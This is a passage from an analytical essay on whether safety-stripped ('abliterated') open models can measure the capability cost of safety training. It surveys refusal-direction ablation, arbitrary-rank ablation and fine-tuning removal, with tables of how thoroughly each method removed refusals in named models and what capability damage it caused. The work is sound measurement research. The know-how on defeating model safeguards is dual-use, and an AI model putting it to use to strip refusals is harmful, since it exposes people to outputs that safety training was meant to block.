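| What happens | Stripped model's score | Estimated tax |
|---|---|---|
| The removal undoes safety training perfectly | 72 | 2 |
| Residue: the removal returns only 1 of the 2 points | 71 | 1 |
| Damage costs 1.5 points | 69.5 | −0.5 |
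| New training data adds 2 points | 71.5 | 1.5 |
| Picking the best of many versions adds 1.9 points | 73.4 | 3.4 |

A tester who used the purely ablated model would conclude that safety training had improved the score by half a point, while one who used the best retrained version would report a tax 70 per cent larger than the real one. They might then disagree about how harmful safety training is, even though they agree about the released model and differ only in what was done to it afterwards. The estimate of 1.5 is the closest of the flawed ones, but only because the new data happened to add nearly as much to the score as residue and damage had taken away.

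A tester can't tell from a single estimate which of these situations applies. An estimate of −0.5 from a purely ablated model implies a true tax of −0.5 if residue and damage are both zero, 2 if they total 2.5 points, and 5.5 if they total 6. Adding questions to the benchmark reduces the estimate's random error but leaves all three possibilities open.

The size of each component also depends on the order in which one counts them. For example, new training can repair damage, so its contribution would be smaller if there were no damage to repair. The total error is the same in any order, but a tester who measures one component in isolation can't simply subtract it from the estimate.

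### Which way each error pushes

The direction of an error is often easier to predict than its size. The table includes two more sources of error. One is changes to the chat template, the fixed markers and text that software puts around a user's message. The other is scoring refusals as wrong answers.

| Source of error | Likely effect on the estimated tax | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Residue | Too low | Too high if safety training had raised the score, because part of the gain remains |
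| Damage | Too low | Too high if a side effect of the edit, such as longer answers, suits the benchmark |
| New training data | Too high | Too low if the new data weakens a skill that the benchmark tests |
| Changed template | Either direction | None if both models receive identical text and handle it equally well |
| Picking the best version | Too high | Too low if the tester picks the version with the fewest refusals and it has more damage |
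| Refusals scored as wrong | Too high as a measure of lost knowledge | No error if the tax is meant to include refused questions |

Damage from stripping could sometimes raise a model's score. Fafuła found that stripped models were more optimistic when predicting share prices. If most of the correct answers on a benchmark were "rise", that optimism would raise their scores, and a tester would count the increase as usefulness that safety training had suppressed.

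A purely ablated model gives a lower limit on a positive tax only if the exceptions don't apply and the tester gives both models the same template, doesn't choose the version by its score, and treats refusals in a way that fits the question. After retraining, some errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so it is neither a lower nor an upper limit. Interpreting it then requires knowing roughly how large each error is.

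## What is left of safety training after removal

Anyone can measure part of what safety training leaves behind by sending a stripped model harmful requests and counting how many it still refuses. But safety training may also change how the model hedges, how it represents harm and what information it retains, and an edit aimed at refusals may not reverse those changes.

### Refusals that survive

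In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) counted the refusals that remained after stripping ten released models, which formed five pairs of an older and a newer release. Young stripped each model with several methods from one tool, then tested the results on 972 harmful prompts that had not been used in the editing. Of these, 200 asked for malicious code and the rest came from four public test sets. WildGuard, a model trained to detect refusals, classified each answer as a refusal or not.

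The methods differ in what they erase. Plain ablation erases the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, much as Arditi and colleagues did. Projected ablation first takes out of that direction whatever it shares with the average harmless request. A third method erases several directions, each representing a different cluster of harmful requests. Arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA) doesn't look for a direction at all, and instead adjusts each targeted matrix until harmful requests produce outputs like those of harmless ones. The percentages of harmful prompts refused were:

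| Model | Original | Plain ablation | Projected ablation | Several directions | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
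| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 | 32.8 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 20.6 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 | 54.6 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 18.9 |

How often a "stripped" model still refuses therefore depends on the method and the model. Plain ablation left Qwen3.8-27B refusing about three quarters of the prompts and Gemma-4-31B refusing as many as before, while ARA left Gemma refusing almost none. No method was best for every model. ARA did far better than projected ablation on Gemma-4-31B and Olmo-3.1-32B, but worse on Qwen3.8-27B.

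Some of the smaller differences are probably chance. Each edit comes from a partly random search, and when Young repeated the search for the two smallest models, the refusal rate changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and once by 25.2. The standard deviation between runs was 9.2 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points. A gap of 20 points between two cells of the table may therefore be mostly chance, but the gap between 90.1 and 0.6 is far larger than this variation. Young also kept only edits that barely changed the model's first-token probabilities on harmless requests, so a less cautious edit could remove more of the refusals.

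Refusals that survive the edit lead to an underestimate of the tax. Suppose a released model loses 8 points on a computer-security benchmark because it refuses some of the questions. Plain ablation removed (89.9 − 74.3) / 89.9, or 17 per cent, of Qwen3.8-27B's refusals. If it removed the same share on the benchmark, the stripped model would regain only about 1.4 of the 8 points. An edit as thorough as ARA's on Gemma-4-31B would regain nearly all of them.

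The problem is smaller on milder questions. Young also tested 350 harmless prompts, most written to look harmful. Refusals of these prompts fell significantly in 41 of 42 stripped models. The exception was the plain ablation of Gemma-4-31B, which had also failed on harmful prompts.

Model design explains some of the surviving refusals. An edited matrix produces nothing along the refusal direction r, but Gemma and OLMo models rescale its output before adding it to the residual stream. They multiply each number by its own learned factor, which can restore a component along r. For example, if r is (0.6, 0.8), the edited matrix might produce (4, −3), which has no component along r because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. Leaving aside a division by overall size, factors of 1 and 2 change this output to (4, −6), whose component along r is 2.4 − 4.8 = −2.4. When Young corrected projected ablation for this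 effect, refusals fell by 3.1 to 19.9 points across the four affected models, but Olmo-3.1-32B still refused more than half of the prompts.

How much refusal remains also depends on the topic of the prompts. Averaged over the three methods that erase directions, the newer stripped Gemma's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than the older one's on the malicious-code prompts, but 6.8 points lower on the public prompts. A tester who checks one kind of question can't assume the result holds for another.

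A tester also can't rely on the refusal count that usually comes with a stripped model. Stripping tools typically search the start of each answer for stock refusal phrases. Across the 42 stripped models, this method agreed with the judge on average, but its result for a typical model was 7 points higher or lower than the judge's. Over full answers, the two methods' agreement on individual responses, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell from 0.73 for the original models to 0.39 for the stripped ones. No human labelled a sample, so it's unclear which method was closer to the truth. A model can also fail to comply without refusing. In the four larger pairs, a separate classifier found harmful content in only about 75 per cent of the stripped models' answers that WildGuard had not classified as refusals.

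### Refusals that the counterfactual model would share

A refusal rate of zero does not prove that safety training has been completely removed, because the counterfactual model might not score zero. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Kissane and colleagues showing that base models already refuse to a substantial degree. A model trained on the same text and then on ordinary instructions could well decline some requests without any safety training. If so, a stripped model that refuses nothing refuses less than the counterfactual would.

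Many refusals have nothing to do with safety. Joad and colleagues computed eleven directions from different kinds of request that a model should decline or that it declines by mistake. Some requests were harmful, some lacked necessary information, some required an ability the model lacked, and some treated the model as a person with a body. The directions differed substantially, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

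Yet all eleven directions had much the same effect when added to the model's internal activity. In Gemma-2-9B, adding any of them at full strength made the model refuse at least 92 per cent of both harmful and harmless prompts. The refusals differed in style. One direction produced statements that the model isn't human, another produced terse expressions of confusion, and others produced warnings about harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus further features that determine the style.

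The directions differed more when they were erased. On a pool of refused prompts, erasing any single direction stopped at most 14.1 per cent of Gemma's refusals, while erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories stopped 81.1 per cent. For an older Qwen model, erasing single directions stopped between 0.9 and 73.5 per cent. Joad and colleagues also report that erasing the safety direction makes refusals of harmful requests collapse but leaves roughly 30 to 50 per cent of other refusals in place. That collapse is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, in which erasing the same direction stopped only 1.8 to 14.1 per cent of refusals, depending on the model.

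A model that asks for a missing document, or explains that it can't smell a user's milk, learned to do so from being trained to be helpful, so the counterfactual model would do the same. If these refusals survive the edit, they are not residue of safety training, and an edit that removes them has damaged the model. Stripping a model more completely can therefore take it further from the counterfactual, even as its refusal count falls.

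### Recognising harm without refusing

A model could stop refusing harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it still does but answers them anyway. Refusal counts would be the same in both cases.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, recorded a chat model's internal state at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the template markers that follow it. At the end of the request, the states for harmful requests that the model accepted were close to those for other harmful requests. By the last marker, they were close to those for other accepted requests. Similarly, the states for harmless requests that the model refused were first close to those for other harmless requests, then to those for other refused requests. The state thus seems to track harmfulness at the end of the request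 and the decision to refuse just before the answer.

Correlations like this could be accidental, so Zhao and colleagues also altered the model's internal state directly. They added to each harmless request a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model normally answered with no. Shifting the internal state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while shifting it along the refusal direction generally did not, even though the latter shift makes models refuse harmless instructions. Interventions can apparently make a model refuse more or less without changing its assessment of the request. Training a model to comply with harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

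Cao, Lyu and colleagues found the same thing for ordinary training data in a much larger experiment, reported in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026). They made 138 versions of eight released chat models by training them further on harmless data, such as general instructions or mathematics problems. In 84 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

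They trained a probe on each original model, a simple classifier that reads the internal state and predicts whether the request is harmful. Then they froze it and applied it to the new versions. Freezing matters because a newly trained probe might find traces of harmfulness somewhere unfamiliar, while a frozen one works only if the signal is still where it was. For each model they calculated

d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / spread of the scores

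and divided the new version's d′ by the original's. A ratio of 1 means that the probe separates the two kinds of request as well as before.

At the last token of the request, the ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. At the last template marker, it fell to a median of 0.38 in the versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 0.87 in the others. The probe still nearly always scored harmful requests above harmless ones there, but by a smaller margin. Cao and colleagues caution that a probe shows what information the internal state carries, not whether the model uses it.

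None of these models had undergone ablation, so applying the result to ablated models is an inference, but it is reasonable for two reasons. Arditi and colleagues compute the refusal direction from states at the template markers, where the signal changed in Cao and colleagues' models. Zhao and colleagues also found that moving states along that direction leaves the model's assessment of harm mostly unchanged.

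It is less clear whether the surviving signal is residue. The counterfactual model would have been pretrained on the same novels, news reports and laws, so it would probably also represent a bank robbery differently from a birthday party. Only what safety training added to that representation is residue. A probe frozen on the released model can't separate that addition from what pretraining produced. Separating them would require a matching model without safety training.

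A leftover tendency to refuse would be better evidence of residue. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained safety-tuned models on only 100 harmless examples, after which some gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7 per cent of harmful requests. They then measured at each layer how strongly the model's internal state favoured words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. The refusal signal still grew through the later layers, as it had before, but the compliance signal now grew earlier and ended higher, so the model complied.

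On this account, the extra training overrides refusal without erasing it, which would explain why refusal is easy to bring back. Training on a few safety examples restored it, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without further training. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations behind refusal are intact. But a model that had never learned to refuse might also respond to such a phrase, because refusing is the most natural way to continue it. If a stripped model relearned refusal from fewer examples than a model without safety training needs, that would be clear evidence that some of the safety training remained.

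Safety training may change a model's outputs without fully changing the representations underneath. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, describes this idea as a hypothesis specific to particular models and interventions. That is fair for the general claim, but the narrower finding that refusal can weaken while the model still registers harm now has support from several model families.

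### Warnings and hedges

Some effects of safety training remain in the model's answers. In their study of language models for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, Wuhrmann and colleagues counted refusals separately from disclaimers, which are warnings about sensitive content that the model adds while still doing the task, such as a note after a translated passage that it describes a disturbing crime. Ablation eliminated Llama-3.3-70B's refusals but reduced its disclaimers only from 7.9 to 5.1 per cent of outputs, so the edit would look completely successful to someone who counted only refusals.

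Other models show that refusing and adding disclaimers are only loosely connected. Gemma 4 refused only 0.2 per cent of the court's translation requests but attached disclaimers to 26.5 per cent of its translations, and to 41.2 per cent of those into English. Someone who removed this model's safety training for the same work and checked only refusals would have almost nothing to measure before or after. OpenAI's GPT-OSS refused 7.0 per cent of the translation requests and added no disclaimers.

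Young found signs of the same habit across many stripped models. Searching the whole answer for stock phrases, instead of only its beginning, gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than the judge's. The difference came mainly from safety warnings late in long answers that the judge classified as compliant.

Any warnings that the counterfactual model would not have added are residue of safety training. How much they distort an estimate of the tax depends on the benchmark. On a multiple-choice test, a warning after the correct letter doesn't change the score. In a translation of a court ruling, an added warning is an error because the original doesn't contain it. A grader comparing two answers might mark the warning down as clutter or reward it as thoroughness.

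### Knowledge that an edit cannot return

Warnings and refusals are habits, and a person editing a model can at least aim at them. Lost knowledge is harder to recover, because ablation has nothing to recover it from. The edited matrix is the released matrix with a projection applied afterwards. With W and D as before, the edited matrix turns an input z into

(I − rrᵀ)(W + D)z

The edited matrix applies the released matrix to the input and then projects the result. If the released matrix gives the same output for two different inputs, the edited matrix does too, because it applies the same projection to that output. Ablation therefore can't separate outputs that safety training has merged, although it can merge outputs that were distinct.

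For example, let r = (1, 0) and suppose that the second input number carries a fact, such as which of two chemicals a question is about. The matrices are

W = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

D = [[1, 0], [0, −1]]

W + D = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

For the input (0, 1), the counterfactual matrix produces (0, 1), which preserves the fact. The released matrix produces (0, 0), because safety training has erased the fact. Projecting (0, 0) still gives (0, 0). Neither the released matrix nor r contains the missing 1, so changing the ablation strength would not restore it.

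ARA has the same limitation, although it is not a projection. It fits each matrix to the outputs the released model produces for harmless requests, and if the released model has lost a fact, those outputs don't contain it. Further training can teach the fact again, but the improvement then comes from the new data.

Even if one matrix in a network has lost a fact, another layer may still store it, and editing an early layer changes the input to later ones. Ablation can therefore bring out knowledge that the released model has but doesn't express. The main question is how much of the capability drop from safety training comes from lost knowledge and how much from unexpressed knowledge.

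Early evidence suggested that safety training withholds abilities rather than removing them. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, makes a model less toxic. In Young's summary, the training left the toxic ability in place and taught the model to bypass it. If safety training generally works like this, little knowledge is lost and a good edit could recover most of what matters. This is probably the best mechanistic argument for using stripped models.

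But bypassing toxic language is a narrow case. It shows that training can suppress an ability without deleting it, but doesn't show that the same training leaves unrelated abilities intact. The drop on factual questions that Sun and colleagues found after additional safety training could reflect forgotten facts or a new reluctance to commit to an answer. If a stripped version regained the lost points without new training, the model must have retained the knowledge. If it didn't, the facts might be gone, or the edit might have missed whatever was suppressing them.

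### Safety built in before post-training

Some developers begin safety work during pretraining by filtering harmful text out of the data or rewriting it. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) tested whether the results survive ablation. The study used published versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that differ in their pretraining data. One version was trained on unfiltered text and another only on text that a classifier had rated safe. Others were also trained on unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones, tags that mark harmful content, dialogues in which an assistant refuses, or all of these.

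Each version received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablation. The version with only filtering and rewriting refused more harmful prompts than any other version before ablation but answered many of them afterwards. The version with the full recipe still refused most harmful prompts after ablation, and its refusals changed least among the safety-pretrained versions. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the relevant cues across many internal features, so that no single direction contains them all.

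The comparison between versions is valuable because they share a size and a basic design. But with only 50 harmful prompts, each prompt changes the result by two percentage points, and the ablation may have targeted the wrong direction. As they describe it, they subtracted each set's own average from the internal states for harmful and harmless prompts, then took the direction in which the combined states varied most. The subtraction removes the difference between the two averages, which Arditi and colleagues use as the refusal direction, so the direction they took may have little to do with refusal. Ablating it did weaken refusals in several models, including Llama 3.3 and the ordinary SmolLM2, but had no effect on Qwen3. The full recipe's robustness could come from the way it distributes safety cues, or the ablation could have missed the direction that mattered in that version.

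Stripping safety training can't restore knowledge that was filtered out of the pretraining data. If a developer leaves out virology papers, the stripped model will lack what was in them. So will the counterfactual model, because it follows the same recipe up to the safety training, filtered data included. On a virology test, filtering lowers both models' scores, so its effect cancels out of the alignment tax as defined here. Filtering therefore causes no error when the stripped model is used in place of the counterfactual one, as long as nobody presents the result as all the capability lost in making the model safe. Measuring that total would require a second pretraining run on unfiltered data.

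The counterfactual model would also have learned refusals in pretraining, and would presumably keep some of them. Ablation does not distinguish these from refusals learned later, since both contribute to the same averages, so a successful edit removes refusals that the counterfactual model would have had.

### Evidence that models can return to an earlier state

Two lines of research suggest that training is more reversible than this implies. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are elastic, meaning that a tuned model tends to move back towards its pretrained behaviour when trained further. The paper treats training as data compression. Pretraining uses vastly more data than later tuning, so training on new data should weaken what the model learned in tuning much more than what it learned in pretraining. In the paper's experiments,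 models with more training towards a behaviour lost it faster when trained on the opposite behaviour, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

If this is right, stripping by further training could leave less residue than one might expect, because the model already tends to return to its pretrained state. But the counterfactual model has also had the rest of its post-training, which is small compared with pretraining too. The same argument therefore predicts that further training will also weaken the effects of that post-training, unless the new data happens to reinforce them. Elasticity is also little help in predicting the effects of ablation, which doesn't train the model on anything.

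The other result concerns the weights themselves. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, recovered a model's earlier weights with high precision, using an image generator and a Mistral language model among their examples. They did not work from a single tuned model. They needed several, all tuned from the same starting point with LoRA, a cheap form of training that leaves the original matrix W unchanged and adds a correction of low rank, which can write in only a few directions. Once the corrections have been merged into the weights, the available matrices are

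W₁ = W + M₁, W₂ = W + M₂, …, Wₙ = W + Mₙ

A single fine-tuned version, W₁, isn't enough to identify the original matrix W, because subtracting any low-rank matrix from W₁ gives another possible W. Each additional version rules out candidates, since W must differ from every version by a low-rank correction. With enough versions whose corrections differ, only the original W fits them all.

Released chat models rarely meet these conditions. A developer normally publishes one finished version of a model and has usually trained all of its weights, so the total change may not be low-rank. Hobbyists publish many LoRA versions of popular chat models, but these all start from the released chat model, so the method would only recover that model, which is already public and includes the safety training. To obtain the counterfactual model this way, an outsider would need a developer who had finished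 all other training first, added safety training separately several times as different low-rank changes, and published each result.

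## What removal damages

An edit that erased every trace of safety training would still give a wrong estimate of the tax if it also damaged the model in other ways. Enough damage can hide a real tax or make safety training look beneficial.

### Most scores barely move

The early evidence was encouraging. Arditi and colleagues ran four benchmarks on each model before and after ablation. For the largest model in each family, the scores changed by the following number of points:

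| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

ARC consists of school science questions, and GSM8K of multi-step school mathematics problems. Leaving TruthfulQA aside for now, no score fell by more than 1.4 points, and seven of the fifteen changes were gains, about as many as chance would produce. The changes were small partly because Arditi and colleagues compared many candidate directions for the edit and favoured those that changed the model's other behaviour least.

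Young tested the 42 stripped models from the study of surviving refusals on five benchmarks: GSM8K, IFEval, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and the Python coding tests HumanEval and MBPP. The average change across the five ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. Individual scores had standard errors of 0.7 to 3.9 points, so many of the smaller changes are probably noise.

Young also tested eight stripped models that other people had published. Four of them refused less than any of Young's own edits of the same release, yet their average scores stayed within a point of the original model's. On Qwen3.8-27B, for example, one published version refused 1.4 per cent of the harmful prompts, against 14.0 per cent for Young's best edit. So removing nearly all of a model's refusals doesn't have to lower its scores much on these tests.

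These figures are net changes, so points that an edit restored could offset points lost to damage. Tests like GSM8K contain little that a model would refuse, so the edit probably has few points to restore there, which would make the net change a fair guide to the damage.

### Where the losses are large

Some losses are much larger than the averages. Arbitrary-rank ablation lowered OLMo-2-32B's score on MBPP, a Python programming benchmark, by 13.2 points, and erasing several directions lowered Gemma-4-31B's by 8.4. Someone who treated the ablated OLMo as the model without safety training would wrongly conclude that safety training had improved its Python score by 13 points.

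The worst damage in the study came from the version of projected ablation that corrects for the rescaling in Gemma and OLMo models. On Gemma-4-31B, the correction cut the remaining refusals from 40.4 to 20.5 per cent, but the corrected model's average score was 21.4 points below the original's. It lost 53.0 points on HumanEval, 33.6 on MBPP, 10.4 on IFEval and 9.7 on MMLU-Pro. Those losses account for almost all of the drop in the average, so its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, can hardly have changed, and testing on GSM8K alone would have missed the damage.

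OLMo-2-32B lost 8.1 points on average after the same correction. Young notes that in both models the corrected edit was also stronger, so the correction itself may not be the cause.

School mathematics is not a safe test either. An earlier study, Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared four stripping tools and measured capability for three of them. One tool, Heretic, searches through many possible edits, while DECCP and ErisForge make theirs in a single pass. The changes in GSM8K score, in points, were:

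| Model | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

If stripping safety training recovered the unaligned model, the resulting change in score would equal the alignment tax, meaning the capability lost to safety training. The released Yi model has only one true tax on GSM8K, but the three tools gave estimates of −18.81, +1.51 and −0.38 points. The standard errors were about 1.3 points, so the gain of 1.51 could easily be chance, but the loss of 18.81 could not. That loss came from Heretic, which lowered the model's score from 70.89 to 52.08, a drop of more than a quarter.

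Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share parts of the network. Even if they do, trying to remove refusals doesn't always harm mathematical reasoning, since DECCP and ErisForge also targeted refusals in Yi without harming its mathematics. But they may have preserved it only because they removed fewer refusals than Heretic did. We can't check this from Young's results, because Young counted the remaining refusals only for Heretic's models.

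Removal seems to damage reasoning models more. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) erased a refusal direction in four open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B, while the models ran, which has the same effect as editing the weights. Compliance with harmful requests rose, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Scores on the harmless reasoning tests AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA and BBEH (a collection of hard reasoning problems) typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent of their original value, so a score of 60 would drop to between 57 and 42.

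The reassuring averages may not apply to models that reason at length, which are the models many people now have in mind when they ask about the alignment tax. Young switched reasoning off in the November 2026 study, and the models that Arditi and colleagues tested in 2024 had no separate reasoning stage.

Part of the explanation may be the length of the solutions. Suppose an edit adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal error at each step. The extra chance of failure is about 1 per cent over 10 steps, but 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent, over 300 steps. This overstates the risk for real models, which sometimes correct their own errors, but it shows how an edit could look harmless on short answers and still do serious harm on long ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models. Both explanations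 may be true, and in either case the edit causes the lost points.

### Why KL divergence gives false comfort

People who strip models usually have a check for this kind of harm. They compare the probabilities that the original and the edited model assign to the first token of an answer, using harmless prompts. The comparison is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

P(i) is the original model's probability for token i, Q(i) is the edited model's, and the sum runs over every possible token. D is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Young (2025) considers values below 0.1 excellent preservation.

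The check predicts capability loss poorly. In that comparison, the Heretic edit of DeepSeek-7B had a divergence of only 0.043, the lowest of the eight models measured, but lowered its GSM8K score by 4.47 points. The edit of Mistral-7B had a divergence seven times as large and lowered the score by only 0.15 points. In the November 2026 study, Young accepted only edits whose divergence stayed under a fixed limit, yet the two largest average losses, 21.4 and 8.1 points, both came from edits that had passed. Across 56 edited models, the rank correlation between divergence and capability change was only −0.03. The limit may explain part of this, because a correlation is hard to see when every model's divergence is low.

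One problem is that the check compares first tokens, so it can miss errors later in an answer. Two models may both begin a programming answer with "Here is a function", so that their first tokens agree almost perfectly, before one of them gets the loop wrong. The check also uses general requests as prompts rather than programming or mathematics problems.

The other trouble is that the size of a shift in probability is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose the original model gives 0.51 to one token and 0.49 to another, and the edit swaps them. The divergence is

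0.51 log (0.51/0.49) + 0.49 log (0.49/0.51) ≈ 0.0008

which is tiny, yet a model that always picks the likelier token now picks the other one. In the middle of a calculation that could be the difference between a plus and a minus. Now suppose the original opens its answers with "Sure" 90 per cent of the time and "Here" 10 per cent of the time, and the edit reverses these. The divergence is about 1.76, enormous by the standards of this check, and the answers that follow may be just as good.

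Searching for the best edit makes the problem worse. A tool that tries a hundred edits and prefers those with low divergence will tend to find some that have low divergence on the first token, regardless of how they change the rest of the answer.

Young tried a broader measure as well. It takes the original model's complete answers to 350 harmless prompts and calculates how much less probable the edited model finds them, averaged over every token:

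divergence per token = average of [log p_original − log p_edited]

Models that had moved further from the original tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of −0.48. Measuring that distance is useful for spotting a suspicious edit, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace benchmarks. A tester who cares about programming still has to run a programming benchmark.

### The drop on TruthfulQA

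Ablation lowered the scores of all five models in the first table on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues describe the drop as consistent across the models they studied. Wuhrmann and colleagues also found a drop of 7.1 points in Llama-3.3-70B.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that ablating refusal may change a model's TruthfulQA answers because the test's categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. They also cite Yang and colleagues (2023), who removed safety training by further training instead of ablation and saw TruthfulQA scores fall too.

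It is hard to tell whether this drop is damage. Safety training may have made the model less likely to endorse conspiracy theories. The counterfactual model would then lack that tendency and also score lower, so the drop would correctly show that the alignment tax on this test is negative. Or the model may have learned the tendency from its other training, and it happened to lie partly along the refusal direction. The counterfactual model would then keep it, and the drop would be entirely damage, corresponding to the term rᵀW in the one-matrix case.

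The result from Yang and colleagues slightly favours the first reading. The same score fell after further training, which doesn't erase a direction and so wouldn't be expected to remove whatever else lies along one. But training a model to comply with harmful requests could itself make the model less truthful. Comparing a released model with its stripped version can't settle the question, because both readings predict the same drop. They differ in the score they predict for a model trained without safety data.

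### Decisions with nothing to refuse

Fafuła tested for side effects on a share-price prediction task that the released models never refused. Each of the four models made 5 predictions per stock per week for 60 stocks over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 predictions.

Fafuła preregistered the hypothesis that the stripped models would predict a rise more often, and they did. The difference was 12.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 for Qwen3 (95% interval 5.0 to 9.7). The intervals account for stocks moving together within a week.

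A rising market does not explain the gap, since both models in a pair were tested under the same market conditions. In the weeks when the market fell, the gap was still 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

Other habits changed too. The released Qwen chose a horizon of one week for about 95 per cent of its predictions, and the stripped one for about 55 per cent. When each model had to write a sentence against its own decision, the stripped models wrote longer sentences with fewer words of doubt per hundred words (2.73 instead of 3.68 in Gemma, and 1.29 instead of 3.46 in Qwen). Fafuła had not fixed the list of doubt words before the run, so the result on doubt is more tentative. All four models produced correctly formatted answers every time, so a check on whether the stripped models still followed instructions would have found almost nothing.

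Fafuła's argument that any difference must be a side effect of the edit where there is no refusal to remove goes too far, because safety training may do more than teach refusals. It could have made a model more pessimistic about investments without making it decline to discuss them. If so, the edit was undoing safety training, not damaging the model. Stated confidence shifted in opposite directions, by −0.008 for Gemma and +0.109 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. That counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out for the optimism, which shifted in the same direction in both models. Repeating the experiment with another publisher's edits and another task would also help, since both stripped models came from huihui-ai and all the decisions were made in one role, in Polish.

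In the same data, the stripped Gemma appeared better at picking stocks than the released model because it bet on rises more often in a period when the market mostly rose. Among the 20 large companies in the sample, its predictions earned an average of 0.57 per cent in weeks when the market rose, against −0.04 per cent for the released model. In weeks when the market fell, they lost 0.61 per cent, while the released model's gained 0.05. The period had twelve rising weeks and six falling ones, so the stripped model averaged about 0.18 per cent a week and the released one about −0.01. A tester who scored the models by their returns would conclude that safety training had suppressed an ability to pick stocks, but would have concluded the opposite in a falling market.

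### Would better methods settle it?

A defender of the shortcut can reply, with some justification, that this damage comes from clumsy edits and that the methods keep improving. Besides projected ablation, Young lists newer variants that restore the original size of the edited weights or avoid directions connected with capability and style. But Young calls the evidence for them thin, because practitioners describe several of them mainly in blog posts and the preprints test models of at most 14 billion parameters. The four published models that refused very little and kept their average scores are better evidence that a clean edit is possible.

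But newer, more elaborate methods don't reliably do less damage. Arbitrary-rank ablation is among the most sophisticated methods in Young's study, and it caused the 13.2-point loss on MBPP. In the earlier comparison, the tool with the elaborate search did the most harm to Yi's performance in mathematics. A tester therefore has to measure the damage in each edited model and can't infer it from the method used.

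Suppose, though, that someone perfects the technique. The developers of these methods judge success by how little the stripped model differs from the released one on harmless requests. Arbitrary-rank ablation has this built into its objective. A perfect edit by that standard would give

Φ(M_S) = Φ(M₁)

on any benchmark that triggers no refusals, and the estimated tax would be

Φ(M_S) − Φ(M₁) = 0

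whatever the true tax was. The damage would be gone, but the residue would now be the entire tax.

Better removal methods help with one part of the problem. A clean edit shows how well the model, with its current abilities, can answer questions that the released version refuses. That gives a sound estimate of how much performance is lost to refusals, which may be most of what many users notice. It doesn't estimate how safety training changed the abilities themselves. An edit that undid those changes would have to shift the model's performance on harmless questions by exactly the right amount, and nobody can aim for that amount without already knowing how much safety training changed that performance.

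### Damage the size of the tax

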